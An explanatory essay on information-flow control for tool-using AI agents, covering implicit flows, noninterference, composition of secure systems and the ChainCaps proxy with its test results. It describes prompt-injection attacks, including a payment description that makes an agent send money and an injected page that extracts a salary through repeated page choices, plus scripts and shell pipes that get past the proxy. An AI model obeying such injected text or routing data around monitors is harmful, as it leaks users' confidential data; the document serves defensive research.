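# Explicit and implicit information leaks in tool-using AI agents: what composition-safety guarantees cover and what they leave out

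## Explicit flows, implicit flows and side channels

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a sequence of software tools to complete a user's task. The tools may search a mailbox, open a file, fetch a web page or send a message, so one agent often has both private data and the means to send it out. Information-flow control, a branch of computer security that dates to the 1970s, offers a way to keep the two apart. Each piece of data gets a label stating who may have it, the label stays with the data as it moves, and the system blocks any action that would deliver the data to someone else. In recent years several research groups have built agents on this principle, some with mathematical proofs.

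What such a proof covers depends on what counts as a flow. An agent can reveal data by putting it in a message, or by acting in a way that lets an observer infer what it read. The terms for distinguishing these are much older than tool-using agents, and most of them still apply.

### The agent loop and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which an agent runs and uses it as the basis for FIDES, a secure agent from Microsoft. The application sends the model the conversation and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call one tool with particular arguments. The application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. The model never executes anything itself, so ordinary code can inspect each request and refuse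 it before the tool runs.

A source is a point where labelled data enters the agent's loop, such as a tool that opens a payroll file. A sink is an action with an effect outside the agent, such as sending an email. Some tools are both. Fetching a web page brings in text and also reveals the visit to the site's operator.

The simplest labels are "public" and "secret", or low and high. A more useful label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent derives something new from two inputs, the result takes the combined label of both, called the join and written ℓ<sub>z</sub> = ℓ<sub>x</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>y</sub>. For sets of readers, the join is the intersection (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*). If Ana and Ben may read a payroll file, and Ben and Carla may read a project memo, then only Ben may read a summary of the two.

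Nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of a conversation shaped a given output of a language model. The safe default is to give every output the context label, which combines the labels of everything the model has read so far. This label can only become stricter as the conversation goes on. In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting label creep, in which one confidential item early in a session restricts everything after it and the system starts flagging tool calls unrelated to that item.

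Once data is labelled, the application sends an email only if every recipient belongs to the reader set of the content. Sometimes the owner of the data wants an exception, as when an employee asks the agent to send her salary to a mortgage lender. A deliberate release of this kind, approved by the policy, is called declassification. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting their agent ask for data to be declassified in general, but decided against it because whether a release is appropriate depends so much on the situation. They preferred to have a person approve the individual call.

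### What an observer learns from a salary file

Suppose an agent has read one employee's pay record, which holds a current salary and a list of past raises. To an outsider, the salary is initially equally likely to be any of 100,000 whole-dollar figures, so learning it exactly means learning log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits.

If the agent emails a summary of the record, the flow is explicit because the message carries content from the file. This is true whether the agent copies the salary figure, rounds it, translates it into French or adds a bonus to it. A recipient who reads the exact salary gains all 16.6 bits, and the message could also include the rest of the file.

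Or the agent may look up tax guidance, opening page A if the salary is above some threshold and page B if it is not. Both addresses are public and fixed, and neither request contains a digit of the salary, but the website's operator learns whether the salary is above the threshold. This is an implicit flow because the agent's choice of action reveals the information. A choice between two pages gives at most one bit on average, and only when both are equally likely. If one salary in ten is above the threshold, the operator gains about 0.47 bits on average, although a visit to page A gives 3.3 bits. Someone who runs only page A and knows that the agent has done the task can also infer from the lack of a visit that the salary is not above the threshold.

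Leaking one bit may be harmless in a single visit, but an attacker can combine bits from repeated visits. *Implicit Flows*, by King, Hicks and colleagues, gives a small program that compares a secret number with a number from the attacker and prints only "greater" or "smaller". An attacker who calls it repeatedly with new numbers can recover the whole secret. By halving the remaining range each time, the attacker could find the salary in 17 comparisons. A count of actions can also reveal a whole secret within a single task. FlowDroid is a tool that scans Android apps for leaks. In *FlowDroid Now Supports Implicit Flows*, its developer, Eric (2013), describes an app that reveals the number 123 by sending the word "hello" 123 times.

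The agent also takes longer when the record is long. An observer on the network who sees only when the agent's traffic starts and stops can estimate the record's length and, from that, roughly the number of past raises. An observer who can reliably distinguish four durations learns at most two bits about the record's length. How much those bits reveal about the salary depends on how closely length and salary are related. Physical or operational traces such as timing, packet sizes and power consumption are called side channels. Implicit flows and side channels together make up the implicit channels.

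### Denning and Denning's conditional, Lampson's bill

The terms "explicit" and "implicit" come from work on ordinary programs. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, call a flow from x to y explicit when the operations that produce it do not depend on the value of x, as in a plain assignment. A flow is implicit when the program moves something else into y, but whether it does so depends on x. Their example is one line long:

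`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

Suppose x is either 0 or 1 and y starts at 1. The conditional sets y to 0 if x is 0 and leaves y unchanged if x is 1. Either way, y ends up equal to x, although the program only writes constants into y and, when x is 1, doesn't execute the assignment that leaks x.

Denning and Denning proposed that a compiler catch implicit flows before the program runs. For each conditional, the compiler compares the label of the condition with the labels of all the variables that either branch could change. It rejects the program if information may not flow from the condition to every one of those variables. Because the compiler checks both branches, it also catches leaks that occur when a branch is skipped and no variable changes. It rejects some harmless programs too, because an exact test would solve the halting problem and is therefore impossible in general.

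A compiler can analyze much less of an agent than of a conventional program. The comparison with the salary threshold happens somewhere inside the model's computation, so there is no `if` statement or second branch for the compiler to read.

Denning and Denning said that their compiler check did not cover leaks through running time, power consumption, noise or electromagnetic radiation. They called these covert channels, a term from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson asked how a customer could use someone else's program without the program passing the customer's data to the program's owner. His list of possible leaks begins with stored files and messages and then turns to subtler ones. The program could encode data in the bill, which its owner has to see; restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak only to "a few bits or tens of bits". The program could also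 vary its load on the machine, sending a signal to another program that observes how fast the system runs. This last leak uses a covert channel, meaning one that was not intended for information transfer at all. Lampson observed that, even with noise, a suitable code gets the data through however small the effect on performance, as long as the effect is not zero, though the transfer may be very slow.

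Lampson had in mind a program that signals on purpose. The slow salary agent doesn't, but an observer who times it learns the same information either way, and Lampson's remedies apply to both. The system can slow the program down or generate spurious disk activity so that its visible behaviour follows a pattern fixed in advance. Alternatively, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate, with less overhead.

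Whether a leak counts as an implicit flow or a side channel depends partly on what the designer has labeled. Denning and Denning mention a process that transmits a confidential number x by locking x files while an observer counts the locks. The process sends no message, but the state of each lock is a stored value, and a designer who labels it can check it like any other variable.

### Noninterference compares two runs

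Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supplied the property that rules out explicit and implicit flows at once. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. Their test is to take any sequence of commands w, delete every command that came from the first group G, and compare what an outside user u sees:

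output to u after w = output to u after (w without G's commands)

Later work mostly states the same idea in terms of data. *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, uses a standard version, which requires that two runs of a program with the same public inputs but different secret inputs produce the same public output. Here are two runs of the salary agent.

| What an outsider sees | Salary $48,000, short record | Salary $92,000, long record |
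| --- | --- | --- |
| Text of the email | "Salary: $48,000" | "Salary: $92,000" |
| Page opened | B | A |
| Time taken | 4 seconds | 9 seconds |

A difference in the email or the page breaks noninterference, but a difference in time breaks it only if the definition lets the outsider measure time. Much of the disagreement over what a guarantee covers is about what the observer is assumed to see. Two related properties are weaker than noninterference. Termination-insensitive noninterference does not count what an observer learns from whether a run finishes, and explicit secrecy applies the two-run comparison only to the operations along a single path, leaving out the choice of path.

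Noninterference is also stricter than most people want. The email to the mortgage lender violates it even though the employee asked for that email, so any usable system must allow some form of declassification.

A monitor can easily enforce some security rules by watching one run at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. A monitor can detect a violation by looking for a file read followed by a network write. Noninterference is harder to enforce because whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in another. Suppose a monitor logs that an agent opened a pay record and then opened page A. The log would be the same whether the agent always opens page A, which leaks nothing, or opens it only for high salaries, which leaks information about the salary. Clarkson and Schneider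 coined "hyperproperty" for requirements of this kind, which concern a set of runs rather than each run by itself.

There are ways around the problem, but all have drawbacks. A monitor can store past runs and compare each new one with them, but *Monitoring Hyperproperties* notes that this takes more memory and time as the number of runs grows. A system can also execute several copies side by side with different secrets. But language models usually choose words partly at random, so two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the salary (Costa and colleagues assume a deterministic model in their proofs). The remaining option is to enforce a stricter rule that can be checked on a single run, for instance that the agent may take no publicly visible action after reading a secret. This is safe, but it stops a great many harmless runs.

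### Taint tracking, and why practical tools stop at explicit flows

Most working tools enforce something weaker. A taint tracker labels data at the source, passes the label on whenever the program copies, transforms or combines it, and raises an alarm if labelled data reaches a forbidden sink. If h is secret, the tracker marks l as secret after `l := h + 1`. But it leaves l public after `if h then l := 1 else l := 0`, although l now reveals whether h was true. Schoepe and colleagues call taint tracking a success story, with support built into the languages Perl and Ruby and into TaintDroid, a leak detector for Android phones. They also call it unsound, meaning that a program can pass the check and still leak.

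Implicit flows are hard to track, as Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld explain in *We are Family*. A tracker has to know at every step which secret conditions the current instruction depends on. This requires a map of the program's branches, which is hard to recover from the optimised or obfuscated code that reaches users. The tracker also has to account for branches that a run does not take. Suppose a program sets l to false, changes it to true if the secret h is true, and outputs l. When h is true, the tracker can detect a write to l under a secret condition and mark l accordingly. Balliu and colleagues call this an observable implicit flow. When h is false, the output still reveals h, but through a hidden implicit flow, because there is no write to detect.

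A purely dynamic monitor can guard against hidden implicit flows by halting the program whenever it writes to a public variable under a secret condition. But it then also halts programs that never output the variable. In an example from Balliu and colleagues, it stops an app that stores a user's location in a temporary variable if the user is inside a certain area, even though the app never sends the location anywhere. They propose a middle setting that tracks explicit and observable implicit flows but not hidden ones.

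Two studies of real code give different impressions of how much a tool misses if it follows only explicit flows. King and colleagues ran a full information-flow analysis on six security functions in Java, three for logging in and three for cryptography. It raised 887 alarms, 870 of them for implicit flows. Of those 870, 725 were false and 145 were true leaks. The 17 alarms for explicit flows were all correct, so a tool restricted to explicit flows would have raised no false alarms but missed 145 of the 162 true leaks.

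*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, 2019) examined 56 programs with known security problems and found that tracking explicit flows was enough to detect most of the problems. Some privacy-related programs, such as scripts that fingerprint a visitor's browser, also required tracking observable implicit flows. None required tracking hidden implicit flows. Tracking implicit flows made label creep more than 40 percent worse.

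Differences between the samples probably explain most of the gap. Most of the JavaScript problems were code injection or denial of service, which work only if the attacker's own text reaches the sink. Login code, by contrast, is designed to branch on a secret. An agent looks more like login code because it reads something and then decides what to do, so the reassuring JavaScript figures may not apply to agents.

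Costa and colleagues nonetheless had a good reason to choose explicit flows for their agent. Full noninterference would essentially forbid every publicly visible tool call after any tool call that might read a secret. For example, once the agent had opened the pay record, it could not open any web page.

The model chooses the page with the salary in its context, so even the fixed, public address of page A carries the salary's label. With the same tracking, the outcome depends on whether the policy treats web requests as a sink. If it does, the check refuses both pages and nothing leaks. If it treats them as harmless reading, both requests go through and the website's operator learns the bit.

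### Integrity and prompt injection

Everything so far concerns confidentiality, or whether secret data can reach the wrong people. The same methods apply to integrity, or whether untrusted data can influence an action that should depend only on trusted data. The labels become "trusted" and "untrusted", and anything the agent derives from a mixture of the two is untrusted. An integrity label can also list the data's possible writers, and this list grows as data mixes, whereas a confidentiality label's list of possible readers shrinks. The counterpart of declassification is endorsement, in which someone vouches for untrusted data.

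Untrusted input can also affect an agent's actions through implicit flows. For example, a stranger's product review may cause an agent to place an order that contains none of the review's text. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls this pattern implicit control influence.

Prompt injection is the main reason integrity matters for agents. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and it sometimes follows instructions that appear in the data. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a payment app. An attacker, Mallory, sends the user a small payment and writes an instruction in its description field. When the user later asks about recent transactions, the agent fetches them, reads the instruction, and sends Mallory $100. Developers can train models to resist such text or filter it out, but Kolluri and colleagues note that these defences give no strong guarantee and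 that sophisticated attacks still get past them. A label check blocks the payment because the context contains untrusted text, whether or not that text influenced the model.

Injection also makes the neglected flows matter more for confidentiality. Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is most dangerous with malicious code, where the attacker decides which flows to exploit, and Balliu and colleagues recommend their middle setting only for code from a trusted author. An agent fits neither description well, because its developer may be honest while a web page it has just read determines part of its behaviour. That page can instruct the agent to open page A if the salary is above $50,000 and page B otherwise, then to repeat the test with a new threshold. After 17 rounds, the owner of the pages knows the salary to the dollar, although no request contained it.

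## McCullough's two machines, each secure alone and insecure together

Noninterference is a test for a whole system, but people usually build systems from parts. An agent may use a mail server from one company and a search tool from another. In 1987 Daryl McCullough published an example showing that joining secure parts doesn't always produce a secure system. A later version, which uses parity (whether a count is odd or even), is easier to follow. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) gives this version in full. McCullough was a co-author, and the passage reuses material from a paper he published in 1990.

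### Two machines that report a parity

Goguen and Meseguer's test deletes the high-level commands and checks that the low-level output stays the same. The test makes sense only for a machine whose inputs fully determine its outputs. When programs run in parallel, the same inputs can lead to different outputs depending on which program runs first. In 1986 Ian Sutherland proposed a test, called deducibility security, for machines whose outputs can vary in this way. Whatever a low-level observer sees must be compatible with every possible sequence of high-level inputs, including no input at all, so the observer can never rule any of them out.

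Machine A receives and sends high-level messages, and it may send one at any time without a prompt. At some point it outputs the low-level word `stop`. It then outputs `odd` or `even`, depending on how many high-level messages it received and sent before `stop`.

A passes Sutherland's test, although the parity looks like a leak. Whatever secret inputs A receives, it can always send one more message of its own before it stops, so both outputs are possible. For example, if A receives one secret message and stops straight away, the count is one and the output is `odd`. If it sends a message first, the count is two and the output is `even`. With no secret input, the count is zero, or one if A sends a message.

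Machine B works the same way except that `stop` is an input. After `stop` arrives, B outputs the parity of the high-level messages it received and sent before `stop`. B also passes, since it may have sent an extra message before `stop` arrived.

Now connect them. A's high-level outputs and its `stop` go to B, and B's high-level outputs go to A. Both machines can still receive secret inputs from outside, and the observer sees both parity words. Let n be the number of high-level messages that pass between the machines before `stop`, and let a and b be the numbers of secret inputs that reach A and B from outside. Then

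A's count = n + a, and B's count = n + b

The two words differ exactly when a + b is odd. The shared messages drop out of the comparison, as a few cases show.

| Secret inputs from outside | Messages between A and B | A's output | B's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 3 | `odd` | `odd` |
| none | 4 | `even` | `even` |
| one, to A | 3 | `even` | `odd` |
| one, to A | 4 | `odd` | `even` |

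An observer who sees different words knows that someone has sent the pair at least one secret input. If the words match, the number of outside inputs was even. Bishop (2024) sets students a version of this as an exercise in *Extra Credit #F*.

When A runs alone, each message it sends changes no visible count except its own, so the message can hide the effect of a secret input. In the pair, each such message also changes B's count, so A cannot make the two words match again, however many messages it sends.

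The inference depends on messages arriving instantly. If a message from B were still on its way to A at `stop`, B would have counted it but A would not have, and the words could differ without any secret input from outside.

Together, the two machines leak at most one bit per run. But Brackin and colleagues warn that it isn't hard to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one. An agent's retry loop can similarly turn a one-bit leak into a large one by repeating it.

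### What "secure alone" means here

Sutherland's test checks which secret inputs are possible given what an observer sees, but ignores how likely each one is. Suppose A sends one message of its own in 10 percent of runs and none in the rest, and each run is equally likely to have zero or one secret inputs. An observer who guesses "one" on seeing `odd` and "none" on seeing `even` is right 90 percent of the time and gains about 0.53 bits per run. A still passes the test because the observer can never be certain. One might therefore suspect that the machines were already leaking separately, and that connecting them only made the leaks obvious.

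McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) examines this suspicion using McCullough's original example. Each of its two machines answers every high-level (secret) input with one high-level output. If a machine has no unanswered input when it receives a `cancel` signal, it may output `nothing-to-cancel`, and McLean supposes that it does so half the time. If the machine answers much faster than anyone can send it secret inputs, it never has an unanswered one. It then outputs `nothing-to-cancel` half the time whatever the secret inputs are, so it leaks nothing, even probabilistically.

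When the two machines are connected in a loop, each treats the other's answer as a new input. A single secret input from outside therefore circulates indefinitely, and one machine or the other always has an unanswered input. Both machines output `nothing-to-cancel` in 25 percent of runs without secret inputs, but in none of the runs with one. Connecting two machines that don't leak on their own can thus create a leak. McLean puts the capacity of this channel at about 0.17 bits per symbol, though his probabilities give about 0.16.

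### Restrictiveness

Sutherland's test ensures that a secret input alone leaves the observer's possibilities unchanged, but not that a secret input followed immediately by a low-level input has the same effect as the low-level input alone. B fails in the second case because, if `stop` arrives right after a secret message, B has no time to send a balancing message and the parity flips. A avoids the problem because it sends `stop` itself and can always send another message first.

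McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, argued for a stronger property, restrictiveness, that closes this gap. Call two states of a machine equivalent, written σ<sub>1</sub> ≈ σ<sub>2</sub>, if they differ only in high-level information. Call two sequences of events equivalent if they are the same once all high-level events are struck out. A machine is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

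1. It accepts any input in any state. (Otherwise a user could learn something about the state from whether the machine accepts an input.)
2. Equivalent inputs, given in equivalent states, can lead to equivalent states.
3. If the machine can produce some output in one state, then in any equivalent state it can produce an equivalent output, and it can end up in an equivalent state.

A secret input on its own is equivalent to no input, so by condition 2 it must leave the machine in an equivalent state. Before `stop`, one secret input takes B from an even count to an odd one. If B were restrictive, those two states would be equivalent, and so would the states B reaches from them after `stop`. But in one of these B can output only `even` and in the other only `odd`, which violates condition 3, so B isn't restrictive.

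Brackin and colleagues prove that restrictiveness survives any such connection. A state of the joined machine is a pair of states, one for each part, and two pairs are equivalent if both parts are. If the first part can send a message from one pair, condition 3 ensures that from any equivalent pair it can send something that looks the same to a low-level observer, perhaps with different high-level messages mixed in. The second part receives these messages as input, and because their low-level content is the same in both cases, condition 2 keeps its states equivalent. The same argument applies when the second part sends to the first. Inputs from outside also preserve equivalence, because each part already handles them correctly.

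The parity pair stops being secure when B receives A's message. A can hide a secret input by sending another message, but that message changes B's later public output.

The theorem also covers untrusted programs. An untrusted program is automatically restrictive if it has a fixed level, receives only data at or below that level, and sends only at or above it. Even a malicious program under these limits can't stop a system from being restrictive if all the other parts are. Context labels treat a language model in much the same way, as something that might put anything it has read into anything it writes.

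One cruder repair is "strong noninterference", which Bishop describes in UC Davis' *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026). It adds to deducibility security the rule that high-level output may occur only if a high-level input caused it. Systems with this property compose, but the rule also excludes a program that copies public data into a secret file, even though a low-level observer of that program sees nothing.

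### McLean's results on which properties compose

McLean looked for a pattern behind these successes and failures and noticed that many security properties have the same form. Each requires that recombining the high-level and low-level parts of one or two possible runs of a system produces another possible run. The properties differ in which parts must stay unchanged. Because they are requirements on a set of runs, like Clarkson and Schneider's hyperproperties, the usual theorems about joining correct programs don't apply to them.

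He then considered three ways to connect two systems. They can run side by side without communicating, one can feed its output into the other (a cascade), or the second can also send output back to the first (feedback). Running side by side causes no difficulty. The other two give these results when both parts have the same property:

| Property | The run that must also be possible | Cascade | Feedback |
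| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separability | All high-level events of one run with all low-level events of another | survives | survives |
| Noninference | The same run without any high-level events | survives | survives |
| Generalized noninterference | High-level inputs of one run with all low-level events of another; high-level outputs may change | survives | can fail |
| Generalized noninference | The same run without high-level inputs; high-level outputs may change | survives | can fail |

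Both properties that can fail under feedback allow high-level outputs to change. In a loop, those outputs become the other part's inputs, so a change that hides a secret in one part must also be compatible with the other part's behavior. According to McLean, these properties can fail because they require certain runs to exist, and feedback greatly reduces the number of possible runs.

The parity machines fit this account. If B sends its high-level messages to another high-level user instead of back to A, B can change its parity without changing A's, and all four combinations of words become possible again whatever the secret inputs were. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback, and gave a composition method that preserves it in systems with feedback.

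Separability and noninference, the two properties that still hold under feedback, both have drawbacks. Separability doesn't allow low-level events to affect high-level ones, and *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* calls it unrealistic to expect in practice. An agent that searches the public web to answer a confidential question would violate it. McLean notes that noninference is too weak in general because it lets an added high-level input influence low-level output.

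Removing possible runs from the design of a single secure machine can also make it insecure. Suppose a programmer implements A so that it never sends high-level messages. This version does only what the original design allowed, but the parity it reports now reveals whether the number of secret inputs was odd.

A diagram of who sends data to whom can miss feedback. In another example from the UC Davis lecture, two low-level programs, Louie and Dewey, each send messages to a high-level program, Hughie, through a buffer that holds one message. Hughie sends nothing back. Louie fills its buffer, tries to send a second message, and outputs a public 0 once that message goes through. Dewey does the same but outputs a public 1. Hughie reads a secret bit and empties Louie's buffer if the bit is 0 or Dewey's if it is 1. Only the program whose buffer was emptied can continue, so the secret bit appears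 as public output. Each program is secure on its own because Hughie has no outputs and the other two have no inputs. When they are connected, though, a full buffer makes the sender wait until Hughie empties it, which passes information back to the sender.

Weaker properties can fail even when neither part sends anything to the other. Progress-insensitive noninterference, which practical tools such as Jif and JSFlow enforce, doesn't count what an observer learns when a secret makes a program stall. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show that this property can be lost when two programs run in parallel and both keep getting turns. For example, a program might output 0 if a secret number is even and nothing if it is odd. The property allows this because the silence could be a stall. But if the program runs beside another that outputs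 1 over and over, a 0 eventually appears among the 1s when the secret is even, and only 1s appear when it is odd. A stall no longer explains the difference, so the pair violates the property. The paper also finds that the stricter version, which counts leaks through stalls, behaves well under composition.

### Two meanings of "compositional"

Calling a security guarantee compositional can mean that labels stay correct as data passes through more components. If each component gives its output a label at least as strict as the labels of the data it used, then so does a chain of any length. The proof is a simple induction, and loops don't break the guarantee because a label never becomes less strict as data goes around the loop. The non-amplification theorem of ChainCaps, a system for chains of agent tools, is compositional in this sense.

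They may instead mean that joining secure components reveals nothing new to an observer. McCullough wanted this property, and checking it requires comparing the possible runs of the joined system.

Correct labels don't guarantee that the observer learns nothing new. Suppose a taint tracker that follows explicit flows labels every high-level message in the parity machines secret, and keeps that label as the message passes from A to B. Each machine adds 1 to a counter when a message arrives or leaves, whatever the message contains, so the counter stays public. The words `odd` and `even` are also public because they are constants. Every label is correct by the tracker's rules, before and after the machines are connected, but the observer still learns whether the number of secret inputs was odd.

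A stricter tracker could label the counter as secret because secret messages determine when it changes. It would then block both parity words, and the pair would be safe. But it would also block A's parity word when A runs alone, even though Sutherland's test allows that output.

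## ChainCaps: a guarantee for chains of tools

An agent's permissions can also cause harm in combination even when each is harmless alone. Suppose a company lets an agent read files, summarize text and send web requests. The agent reads a confidential document, summarizes it and posts the summary to an outside address. Each call passes its own permission check, yet confidential information has left the company. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this permission laundering in *ChainCaps*. Their system, also named ChainCaps, enforces a rule that restrictions on data never loosen as the data passes from tool to tool. It is compositional in that labels stay correct along a chain, a weaker guarantee than the one McCullough wanted for his machines.

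Chains of tools create vulnerabilities in real applications. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with a total of 998 tools. They confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of the vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. But they were mainly looking for attacks on integrity. In their leading example, an agent searches for a software patch, downloads one, saves it to a file and runs it, so a stranger's text runs as code. The study is good evidence that testing tools one at a time misses many vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence about how often confidential data leaks.

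### Sink budgets

ChainCaps is a proxy, a program that relays calls between the agent and its tools. It works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and requires no changes to the agent or the tools. A manifest labels each tool as a source, a sink, or a transform that turns some data into other data, such as a summarizer.

A sink privilege is permission to do one kind of thing within some scope. For example, `send_http(*)` permits web requests to any address. This example comes from *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (Karunanithi, 2026), a later study that runs the ChainCaps software. A budget is the set of sink privileges attached to a piece of data. If a budget contains a broad privilege, it also contains every narrower one, so data that may go to anyone in the company may also go to Ana.

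Data from a source starts with the budget in that source's manifest. When a tool combines inputs x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub> into an output y, the proxy computes

B(y) = B(x<sub>1</sub>) ∩ … ∩ B(x<sub>n</sub>) ∩ P

where B is the budget of a value and P is the tool's pass-through limit, meaning the most that its output may keep. A summarizer that passes everything on has an unlimited P. A cautious company could give another tool a P that contains only display to the user, and then nothing that came out of that tool could go anywhere else.

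The manifests published with ChainCaps let data from the file reader go to the user's screen and to temporary files. Calendar data may go to the screen and to email addresses inside the company, and public web data may go anywhere. If the salary from earlier is in an ordinary payroll file and the summarizer has an unlimited P, the budgets are as follows.

| Data | User's screen | Temporary file | Internal email | Any web address |
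| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payroll file | yes | yes | no | no |
| Calendar entry | yes | no | yes | no |
| Public news | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Summary of payroll and news | yes | yes | no | no |
| Summary of payroll and calendar | yes | no | no | no |

Adding public news to the salary removes no privileges, since the news has every privilege. The result in the last row is stricter than either of its inputs. A label with only the values "public" and "secret" couldn't produce this result, because payroll and calendar data would both be secret.

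Before a sink runs, the proxy checks that the data going into it still has the privilege the sink needs. An email to a colleague needs the internal email privilege, so the agent can send her the calendar entry but not the summary that mixes it with payroll data.

ChainCaps uses a context budget, its counterpart to the context label, for what the model itself writes. This budget is the intersection of the budgets of everything the model has read so far. It starts unlimited and stays unlimited after the model reads a news article. Once the model has read the payroll file, only the screen and temporary files remain in it, and reading more news doesn't restore the other privileges.

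### The non-amplification theorem

The theorem behind ChainCaps can be put in one line. If data from a source s contributes to a value v through any chain of tools, then

B(v) ⊆ B(s)

so v can go nowhere that the data from s could not go directly.

The proof uses the same simple induction as the one for labels. Each output's budget is an intersection that includes the budget of every input, so it can only stay the same or shrink. If the payroll budget lacks `send_http(*)`, data derived from the payroll can't gain that privilege, however many times the agent summarizes, translates or merges it.

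*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a system that labels the whole conversation with a set of permitted readers and a level of trust. After any series of reads, the label is the intersection of the reader sets, paired with the lowest trust level, so the order of the reads doesn't matter. If there are finitely many possible readers and trust levels, the label can tighten only finitely many times.

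Both proofs are easy because set intersection does the work. The assumptions matter more.

The first is that the manifests are correct. If a manifest wrongly gives the payroll tool `send_http(*)`, the salary leaks even though every step of the proof still holds.

Every step also has to go through the proxy. If two programs exchange data outside it, the proxy can't take the intersection, and the data can come back under whatever budget the next source has.

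The theorem applies only to chains with no declassification, because declassification is meant to widen a budget. It therefore does not cover the email to the mortgage lender, even if the employee properly approved it.

Finally, the theorem covers only data that contributes to the arguments of the sink call. It doesn't cover influences on whether the agent makes the call or why.

A check on arguments can miss a leak even when all the flows are explicit. In one of Kravchenko and colleagues' test scenarios, a tool called `share_legal_packet` reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. A check on what the agent has read before the call finds nothing wrong, because the monitor registers the read only after the email has been sent. To prevent this, APPA adds the ledger's declared restrictions to the label before it decides whether to allow the call. In ChainCaps,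 a manifest author would have to recognize that such a tool is both a source and a sink, and describe what it reads as well as what it receives.

### Results on 82 tasks

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks with five models from three providers, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen 3.5, and ran each task three times. Some tasks contained an attack and others were ordinary work. ChainCaps reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from between 25 and 68 percent, depending on the model, to between 0 and 4.8 percent. The agents still completed 96 to 100 percent of the ordinary tasks. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each tool call.

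Newer models have replaced those five, but this shouldn't affect the result much, since the proxy applies the same rule whatever the model. Jiang and colleagues also adapted 46 attacks in the style of two existing benchmarks and replayed them through the proxy, which blocked them all. In a further exercise, the attackers knew about the defense and tried, for instance, to abuse declassification. The proxy blocked all 14 of their attacks.

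The tests also suggest which parts of the mechanism matter. On 163 recorded traces, removing the intersection rule reduced blocking by 17 percentage points. Removing any one of scopes, context tracking or pass-through limits reduced it by 7 to 10 points.

The evaluation's tasks deliberately concentrate on failures of composition, so the 25 to 68 percent is not an estimate for everyday use. The evaluation also counts an attack as successful only if restricted data reaches, or helps to authorize, a sink outside that data's budget. An agent that revealed a salary through its choice among permitted actions would be scored as secure, so the near-zero success rates provide evidence about explicit flows but almost none about implicit ones.

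The choice of tasks may also partly explain the high completion rate. Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA because an agent that has read something restricted often can't finish its job. With one of their models, the full system completed 87 to 89 percent of a set of long office tasks. Completion dropped to 56.5 percent without the isolated side conversations in which APPA can read sensitive or untrusted data, and to 35 percent without its suggestions for getting past a block. ChainCaps would presumably have the same difficulty on long tasks that mix several confidential sources.

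### Scripts and shell pipes

No attack succeeded in seven of the 12 categories, including direct theft, theft through files and mixing several sources. Most of the attacks that did succeed involved code. An agent can write a script to a temporary file and run it later. The proxy can check the write, which looks harmless, and the request to run the script, but not the payroll file the script opens or the address it contacts. Shell pipes have the same effect in a single call, since one command can read a file and pass its contents directly to another that uploads them. Shell attacks and indirect prompt injections each succeeded 8 percent of the time on average. Attacks that saved a script to run later succeeded 5 percent of the time on the models other than Qwen 3.5.

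These flows are explicit, so they violate the visibility assumption rather than reveal a gap in the theory. Jiang and colleagues conclude that blocking them requires enforcement below the proxy.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind. The system, FLOWSH, runs each shell command in a sandbox and, without trying to understand the script, records which files the command opens and which servers it contacts. It counts everything the command opens as an input, even a file the command never reads, and applies the combined label to everything the command writes or sends. FLOWSH holds back changes to files until the command has finished and the system has checked them. It has to check web requests before they are sent, because they can't be recalled.

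Kim and colleagues tested ChainCaps by assuming that an attacker controlled everything the model wrote as soon as the attacker's text reached it. None of 40 attacks succeeded with ChainCaps, while 3 of 39 succeeded with a standard sandbox and all 51 succeeded with an unrestricted one.

This is slow compared with a proxy that adds a fraction of a millisecond. A shell call took 412 to 982 milliseconds under FLOWSH, against 61 to 78 in the unrestricted sandbox. On office tasks with nobody available to approve exceptions, FLOWSH completed 58.8 percent and the unrestricted sandbox 94.1 percent. Most of the gap came from tasks that needed both untrusted and confidential data, where FLOWSH completed 6 of 27 runs. An ideal approver raised the overall completion rate to 88.2 percent, with about one approval request per completed task.

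### The comparison with FIDES and PFI

Jiang and colleagues also report that ChainCaps does better than two other defences, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI). They replayed recorded attacks under each defence and measured the share it blocked. ChainCaps blocked 24.4 to 63.1 percent, depending on the model. The baseline named after FIDES blocked 7.7 to 24.4 percent, and the one named after PFI blocked 3.0 to 13.7 percent.

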